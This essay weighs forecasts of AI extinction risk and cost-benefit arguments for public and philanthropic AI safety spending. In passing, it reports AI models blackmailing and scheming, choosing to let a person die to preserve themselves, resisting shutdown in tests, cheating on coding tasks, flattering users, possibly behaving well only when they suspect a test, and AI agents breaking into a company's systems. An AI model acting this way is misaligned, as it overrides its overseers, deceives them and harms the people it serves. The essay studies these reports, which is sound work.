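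The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show up on the chart. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises readers to ask what data any such forecast came from. Most of these forecasts were based on very little data.

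A good track record would help, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't be used to detect the error that matters most here, which is overestimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. A judge would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of finding that the exact forecaster gets the better score.

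This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones, since the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. A judge who asked only about rare events would catch the exaggeration much sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million risks. Almost certainly none will happen, but if that person's figures were right, the chance of this would be only about 5%. The outcome is therefore about 20 times as likely under the true figures as under the exaggerated ones. Tournament organisers could use such questions to find out who habitually exaggerates rare dangers, though skill at judging those dangers might not carry over to AI.

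They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay, asking how they could know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. This is a good objection, because a claim about what makes extinction more likely is itself a claim about existential risk and needs the same kind of evidence.

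Their better argument, about the burden of proof, is that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong reason to demand more evidence before banning something, but a much weaker reason not to fund research, which restricts hardly anyone's freedom. They also accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. A donor can therefore agree with nearly everything they say and still fund AI safety.

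In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, which he calls fortunate. He recommends that analysts also use methods that don't require a probability. The break-even risk can be used this way, because people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may still agree that it is above the break-even level.

### Predictions that fall due before a catastrophe

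A theory of AI risk could become more credible by predicting how today's systems behave. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim is that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about the weaker systems that come before such powerful ones. They don't ask for proof that a system like the one the book describes already exists, which would be unreasonable.

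Yudkowsky and Soares do list some evidence in an online appendix. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming. Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that the AI company Anthropic constructed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users into delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares see all this as what one would expect from AI systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler, whom Grok praised, was a real person.

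But the "human drives" theory rules out as little as the "alien drives" theory does, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and there is a human precedent for almost anything bad a model could do. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to look for behaviour that one makes likely and the other makes unlikely. A model that kept pursuing a goal no person would have, even when this earned it no approval, would be much better evidence of alien drives than a model that flatters people.

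Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory is unfalsifiable also conflicts with another of their arguments. They say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, yet millions use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, see this. If they are right, the theory does make a prediction, and the prediction has failed. Their real complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares have behaved. They say the two men did not foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards insisted that their views had always been compatible with such models. That is a fair reason to trust the two men's forecasts less, but it doesn't show that the theory can't be tested by writing down its predictions in advance.

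Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because companies train models until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Even if most possible motives for sharing food were sinister, they argue, nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. The comparison works because people have known many coworkers and very few were poisoners. There is no such record for AI systems much more capable than today's, and the blackmail and cheating are at least some specific evidence that training doesn't always produce the intended motives.

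The two sides also disagree about whether AI developers can rely on trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must get the goals right before an AI system becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are roughly as powerful as Microsoft, which they note would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. That would give people time to notice problems and fix them. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which models became far easier to control. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak AI systems to be controllable, so this progress is poor evidence about whether strong ones will be.

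Safety tests are slightly more informative. If power and survival are useful for almost any goal, we would expect some AI systems to resist being switched off, and in tests in 2025 some did. The testers had designed the scenarios to tempt them, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but are little evidence of how common it is. In some 2026 tests, newer models misbehaved much less often, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But newer models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. A model with bad motives would behave well too if it suspected a test, so the likelihood ratio for good behaviour is close to 1. To learn more, researchers need tests that models can't recognise, or ways of examining what happens inside the models.

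The post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a position between the two. Its writer agrees that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. Much of anyone's estimate then depends on their prior beliefs and on whether they give more weight to theory or experience. The writer expects trial and error to solve the problem, but still thinks AI safety work is important.

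### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought that formal debates reward clever put-downs, and that people should bet on "verifiable predictions" rather than on which speaker will persuade an audience. He still thought most scenarios in which AI kills everyone are preposterous.

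His reasons, also in the letter, were that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit from animals to people to superintelligent machines.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied by examining Pinker's predictions. He says that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 they discussed GPT-3's failure to answer how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer it. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive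 in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

He also argues that intelligence in AI systems is more general than Pinker thinks. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. This is decent evidence against the claim that AI will be good at some problems and bad at others. It does less to answer Pinker's point that even a brilliant system needs experiments, which take time, to learn about the world.

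Pinker's failed predictions show that a sceptic can be as badly wrong as anyone. But he was predicting what AI would be able to do, and he could be wrong about that and still be right that AI won't kill us. In Carlsmith's argument, his predictions bear mainly on the step about whether the technology arrives, and most of the doubt is about the later steps.

In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a mock scorecard of the exchange written in Rand's voice. The phrase is unkind but partly fair, because Alexander's range can't come from measurement. But "preposterous" also expresses a mood, and it gives no number.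 If Pinker means that the risk is below one in a thousand, that is also an estimate, and ten years without a catastrophe would do almost nothing to confirm it.

Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027 was about six weeks away when he was writing. However, the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier stage of the story. When the scenario came out, Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for that stage, but said their median dates were somewhat later. If they gave 2027 a 20% chance, for example, they thought an uneventful 2027 was 80% likely. An uneventful 2027 should still make readers somewhat less inclined to believe them, and each further year without the predicted advances should reduce that confidence a little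 more.

### Forecasts that people have already scored

The Persuasion Tournament included many short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. These concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The main result of the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall.

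The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the specialists did, which weakens one reason for preferring their much lower estimates of AI risk, their record of accuracy. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then occurred, while the specialists had given 24.6%. Both groups had thought these advances unlikely and so underestimated the pace of AI. As with Pinker's predictions, these results are evidence about what AI can do and only indirectly about how dangerous it is. And 38 questions are far too few to show which group is better at judging very small risks.

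Another approach is to look for questions whose answers would change people's minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers each side expected to change its estimate the most.

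To raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 20%, an event would have to be about 200 times as likely if the world were heading for catastrophe as if it were not. Few events before 2030 could provide such strong evidence, so it would take several weaker signs, each largely independent of the others, to change the estimate that much. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements in the study came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

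80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon a catastrophe might happen. A catastrophe 500 years from now would matter a great deal to a longtermist, but it isn't relevant to an argument about people alive today.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to make the search for useful questions more systematic. They asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would most change their estimates of a later one, and these interviews produced 75 questions. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never saying in advance what would change their minds. This method requires people to do that, and it would be just as useful for sceptics.

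Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters. The AI-run forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing in 2026 cover losses from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. When the institute surveyed its expert panel about catastrophe, it also asked about smaller AI harms, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Harford likes this approach because people will be able to observe the smaller losses, which might reveal something about the larger ones.

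Small AI disasters may not reveal much about the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers applying a method used to study deaths from terrorism, which fits a trend to the many small events and extends it to the rare large ones. AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable trend. Even with enough data, the trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction from today's AI, while people are worried about future AI. The method works for asteroids because large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones. Forecasts of small AI disasters are still useful because they help show who understands AI's effects on society.

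### The size of the future

Popper's followers object more fundamentally to longtermism, arguing that the expected number of future lives is undefined. There are infinitely many possible futures, and the proportion of an infinite collection with some property can depend on how the collection is ordered. If black and white balls alternate forever, half seem to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two thirds seem to be black. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the probability of extinction seems to depend on the order in which the futures are listed.

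The same argument would rule out weather forecasts, since there are also infinitely many ways tomorrow might go. Meteorologists can still give a probability of rain because they sort the possibilities into a few groups and estimate the chance of each group. It is also possible to assign a probability to each of infinitely many single cases, since the infinite series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to exactly 1. The puzzle about the balls arises only if every ball must have the same probability.

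Their argument about knowledge is better. The future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. Someone in 1200 could not have thought the internet improbable, because they had no idea what it was. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi uses similar reasoning about AI. She calls the claim that machines will probably outsmart us by 2030 baseless, because nobody can specify what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one cleverer than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that her argument "proves too much". If forecasters had to know how an invention works before giving it a probability, they could never expect any new technology, however close it was. They can often extend a trend in what machines do without knowing how the next machine will work.

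Häggström's answer works much better for the next few years than for the next million. Trends are very weak evidence of how many people will live in the distant future, and no observation in our lifetimes could show whether the right figure is a trillion or a thousand times that. The critics therefore have a good point that a longtermist can always choose a number large enough to win the argument, which makes it tempting to multiply tiny probabilities by vast benefits. Longtermists who publish such numbers usually offer them as illustrations, and argue that their conclusion would hold with much smaller ones. It would be reasonable to ask them how small the future population could be before their conclusion changed.

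### The effect of money

In arguing for the new mathematical institute, Gowers assumes that mathematicians might reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%. We couldn't tell from the outcome whether that was a good guess. If humanity survives, it would probably have survived without their work, and if it dies out, they may still have reduced the risk.

Researchers can test mosquito nets by giving them to some villages and not others and counting the deaths, but there is only one world in which to try AI safety. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it's unclear even what the comparison should be. For climate change, one can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no realistic version of AI development without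 any safety work.

This also complicates forecasts of the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and were confident of diverting it, they might truthfully put the chance of disaster near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance may be assuming that people will do a great deal of safety work. In that case, the figure doesn't measure how dangerous AI would be without that work, and a funder needs to know how much the work lowers the risk.

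Researchers can test some of the links between safety work and lower risk, such as whether a training method makes models deceive people less often, whether it still works on a more capable model, and whether other companies adopt it. But nobody knows how much a drop in deception on a test lowers the chance of a catastrophe, whereas engineers know roughly how much a stronger dam wall lowers the chance of a flood.

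## Testing the case against ordinary government cost-benefit rules

Governments often pay to reduce small risks of death, for instance by putting up crash barriers or limiting air pollution. They use standard cost-benefit analysis to decide whether such measures are worth funding, and Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes. If AI safety passes this test, a government has a reason to fund it whatever its view of the far future.

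### The value of a statistical life

The method starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the amount one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

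Economists estimate the figure either from surveys or from people's behaviour, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or how much extra employers have to pay them for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European ones tend to use surveys.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.8 million for 2021. In its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the department tells analysts to raise this figure as prices and incomes rise. To assess a new rule or road, analysts multiply the figure by the number of deaths they expect the project to prevent, and compare the result with the cost.

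Government cost-benefit rules also discount benefits that arrive later. At a rate of 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, while the office that oversees federal regulation asks agencies to try both 3% and 7%.

Agencies do not always follow cost-benefit analysis. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the Environmental Protection Agency has decided to count only the costs to industry when it sets air pollution limits. Shulman and Thornley think their proposal is feasible partly because cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool, though they admit that many people find the risks hard to grasp and that politicians have little incentive to reduce them. The agency's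 decision is a further obstacle to adopting the proposal, but it doesn't affect whether their calculation is correct.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Their programme would run for ten years and cost the US government less than $400 billion. It would pay for vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, measures against nuclear war, and AI safety. The calculation has five steps:

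1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe kills at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion. If Americans are as likely to die as anyone else, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. There are 330 million Americans, so the programme saves 181,500 of them in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
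5. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

$$\frac{\$1.27\text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

The programme therefore returns about $1.60 for every dollar. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved would go to people already alive in 2025. That share is worth about $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost. The rest would go to children born during the decade. Most of them will be born whether or not the programme goes ahead, so many person-affecting views would count them too.

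Most of these choices are cautious. The sum leaves out everyone outside the United States and all the smaller disasters the programme might prevent. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The first step is much harder to check than the others. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the 0.1 percentage points in another form. The more generous result, which is about twelve times the cautious one, is also hard to check. A factor of five comes from raising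 the risk reduction to 0.5 points, a number they offer as their own judgement.

### A separate test for AI

AI safety is a small part of the programme. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending: roughly $300 billion for preventing pandemics, up to $10 billion for nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion for AI.

The pandemic measures can also pass the cost-benefit test on their own. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they are worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. This argument relies on how often such pandemics have happened, and nobody can make a similar one for AI. The whole programme could pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing, so passing is no evidence that AI safety is worth funding.

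Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI money separately, but their figures make it easy to do. If 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction are worth $646 billion, then $10 billion breaks even at

$$0.1 \times \frac{10}{646} \approx 0.00155 \text{ percentage points}$$

The AI spending passes the cost-benefit test if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by a little under 0.0016 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. If only Americans already alive count, the reduction has to be 0.0019 points. If all Americans count and the department's current $14.2 million replaces the $7 million, 0.0008 points is enough.

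People have little intuition for numbers this small. It is easier to judge what share of the risk the money would have to remove, which depends on how big the risk is.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |

The first row roughly matches Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century, if the risk is the same in every decade. For someone who accepts that estimate, $10 billion of spending need only remove about 0.15% of the risk (one part in 650) to pass the test. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade. Extinction would kill every American rather than five ninths of them, so on their figure the money would have to remove slightly under 2% of the risk.

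Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from other publications, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative. They also treat all of Ord's 10% existential risk from AI as the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people, although humanity could lose control to AI without most people dying. If half of Ord's AI catastrophes would leave most people alive, the relevant risk is nearer 0.5% a decade, and the spending has to remove about 0.3% of it, which is still a small share. Their assumption that the risk stays constant could be wrong in either direction, as they point out, because the most dangerous years for AI may come later than this decade.

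Some of the evidence that $10 billion would do this much is about what the money buys. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, and $10 billion would pay for more than 270 grants of that size. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. This shows that donors can pay for expertise that a leading company wants after a real failure, but not how much a good investigation lowers the chance that billions of people die.

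Economic models can't fill this gap either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between making its systems more capable, researching safety and serving customers. In the main version, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Even a real effect one hundredth as large would pass the government's test many times over. But the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous, and Gan chose the numbers that determine how quickly this happens. The results are useful for comparing two ways of providing resources for safety research, as Gan intended, but they aren't evidence of whether the research works.

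Safety work could also make things worse. Gan separately considers the case where it also advances capability, which could happen if a technique that makes models more obedient also makes them more profitable and speeds up the race to build stronger ones. A government has to average over the good and bad possibilities, and if the average effect is negative, the work fails even a low threshold.

Even so, 1 in 65,000 is a very low threshold for anyone who puts the risk near 1% a decade. To reject the spending, they would have to think that safety research is almost useless, or that its harms roughly cancel its benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% could reject it without believing either, because the $10 billion would have to remove 15% of the risk to meet the threshold, which is a large reduction for that amount of money.

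### Jones's model

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones looks for the best amount for a country to spend, which is a broader question than whether $10 billion would pass a cost-benefit test. He assumes that AI development goes ahead, having considered whether it should in an earlier paper.

Jones begins with two comparisons. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. His second comparison uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000.

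But a country can't simply pay to make the risk vanish, so Jones builds a model. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The probability that it does is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, *x* is the amount spent, and α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones chooses the value of α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

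| Input | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of future generations | 0 | 0 |

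With the main values, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, or if a life is worth $5 million.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges ten million times and solving the model each time. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65.1% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between, so small changes in the inputs can switch the best choice between a huge programme and none.

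Jones then gave some weight to the future by adding one more generation as large as the present population. The average rose to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%. A purely selfish calculation that allowed the risk to go as high as 10% had a slightly larger effect, with an average of 20.7% and no spending in 12.8% of runs. In this model, a disagreement about the size of the risk can matter as much as a modest concern for future people.

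He also works out when it is best to spend nothing. With some approximations, the condition is

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, measured in years of GDP. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, which in his model is the same as GDP. The removable risk is half of 1%, so *W* is 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. In slides from July 2025, Jones notes that making the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller would bring this down to 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

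These figures are inconsistent. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, nobody should pay more than that for it. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only part of the risk. The error seems to be in the units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, so the benefits look ten times too large relative to the spending.

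A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Suppose the country spends a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person. On Jones's main parameter values, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and this amount removes half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good in his model, return less than 50 cents each.

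With the units corrected, *T* drops out of the condition, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With Jones's main values, the best amount to spend is therefore zero, and most of the random draws would give zero too. If the other inputs stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk reaches somewhere between 2% and 3%. Many people who worry about AI put the risk at least that high, but the 2026 expert panel's median for a much smaller catastrophe was only 2% by 2050. Jones's headline claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases even with no weight on future generations, doesn't follow from his inputs.

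This weakens the case for spending whole percentages of GDP on AI safety, but it is much weaker evidence against spending $10 billion. A year's GDP for the United States is about $28 trillion on Jones's figure, and nobody knows what spending that much on AI safety would achieve. His formula then assumes that a small sum works almost as well, dollar for dollar, as the first part of a huge one. On his main values, $10 billion lowers the risk by about 0.00012 percentage points. That is well below the reduction needed for the spending to pass a cost-benefit test on Shulman and Thornley's figures, even allowing for the fact that Jones's catastrophe kills everyone. If the first few billion dollars pay for good ideas that nobody has tried, they could easily reduce the risk by ten times as much as his curve implies, though they could also reduce it by less.

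Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With Jones's main parameter values, the same sum would lower it by only about 0.005 points. Part of this twentyfold gap may be justified, because most of their $400 billion would go to pandemic measures, which are better understood than those for AI. But neither side measured how much spending on AI safety reduces the risk.

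Jones's own guesses have changed considerably. In a rough calculation in January 2025, he assumed that the risk was 1% and that spending 1% more would lower it by 0.01% of its size. By July he had made the spending ten times as effective and the risk ten times smaller, which gave the same answer, 1.8% of GDP. He offered all of these guesses as cautious lower values, so they don't contradict one another, but he could not have changed measured values so easily. On his last slide he asks what evidence there is that such spending works, and he leaves the question open.

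### Is a catastrophe like a car crash?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small, familiar risks, such as those a worker accepts by taking a slightly more dangerous job for better pay. That worker is not thinking about a disaster that would also kill their family and everyone else. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the usual figure is too low for deaths in such a disaster. The Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would also be unpleasant. This argument is weaker for AI, since nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would kill people.

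There is a reason to place a lower value on each life saved when the risk is large. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not all pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance, because many of them don't have $100,000. Jones accounts for this by giving each dollar more weight as people have less left to spend. This adjustment hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's programme, which costs about $1,200 per American over a decade. It affects the AI part even less, since that costs $10 billion, or about $30 per American.

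A more serious problem is how to count the years of life lost. The value of a statistical life is usually the same for an 80-year-old as for a child, but some health economists prefer to value each year of good health. Shulman and Thornley also try this method. At $100,000 a year, their 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, which American researchers often cite, the benefit would be about half that, and the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. They reply that the $50,000 figure became popular in the 1990s and hasn't been adjusted for inflation since.

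The AI spending would still pass fairly comfortably at the lower figure, where it would need to reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points instead of 0.0016. Reasonable ways of valuing a life move this threshold up or down by a factor of perhaps three or four. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and careful estimates of how much the spending would reduce it, if anyone made them, could differ just as much. Someone who wants to reject AI safety spending on cost-benefit grounds would do better to dispute those estimates than the $7 million figure.

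### What people now spend on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley's calculation used a figure of less than $100 million a year for spending on AI catastrophe risk, which is now badly out of date. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers and donors, lists what each of the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total, and the foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI is expected to give about $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025.

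Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The figures also leave out what AI companies and governments spend themselves, so the true total is probably higher. Nobody knows by how much, partly because it is hard to say which of a company's efforts to make a model reliable count as safety work.

Shulman and Thornley allowed up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, or $1 billion a year. Philanthropists alone now expect to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, so a government considering spending $10 billion today has to ask what it would achieve beyond what donors already fund.

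Further spending would probably achieve less than the first $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley explain why with an example about engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point, because less risk remains. AI safety could work the same way if, for example, better training made dangerous systems rarer and better monitoring caught more of those that remained.

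On the other hand, $1.8 billion is still small compared with the industry. Jones's 1% of GDP would be about $280 billion a year for the United States, more than 150 times as much. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic alone has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power over several years. Safety spending may well be neglected, as such comparisons suggest, but the size of the industry doesn't directly show how much another dollar of safety work would reduce the risk.

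Spending may soon grow much further. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If one dollar in twenty went to AI safety, the 2026 total would more than double. But that money would depend on the success of the companies whose systems it was supposed to make safe, so it could disappear if their share prices collapsed. Government money would not depend on them in the same way, which is one reason for public funding that the cost-benefit calculation doesn't include.

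## Comparing AI safety with the best charities, counting only people alive now

A donor who could give to a good charity has a much stricter standard for cost-effectiveness than a government that will pay $7 million to save a citizen's life. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that the average cost of saving a life through its grants from 2022 to 2024 was $5,500 for mosquito nets, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

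The donor's standard is about 20 times as strict as the government's, not 1,750 times, as dividing $7 million by $4,000 would suggest. The gap is smaller mainly because the donor counts everyone in the world and Shulman and Thornley's government counts only Americans. To match nets at $4,000 a life, $10 billion of AI safety spending has to save 2.5 million lives in expectation. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the spending has to reduce the risk by 0.03 percentage points, compared with a little under 0.0016 points for the government. The gap is also narrower because Shulman and Thornley discounted the benefits by half and assumed that the catastrophe would spare four ninths of the population.

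### The break-even risk

Suppose, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 1% of the risk in relative terms. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, each $100 therefore saves

$$\frac{p \times 0.01 \times 8.2\text{ billion}}{10\text{ million}} = 8.2\,p \text{ lives}$$

The AI rows in this table are original arithmetic from that formula, not published estimates. They assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

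| Use of the money | Cost per life | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | $12,200 | 0.008 |
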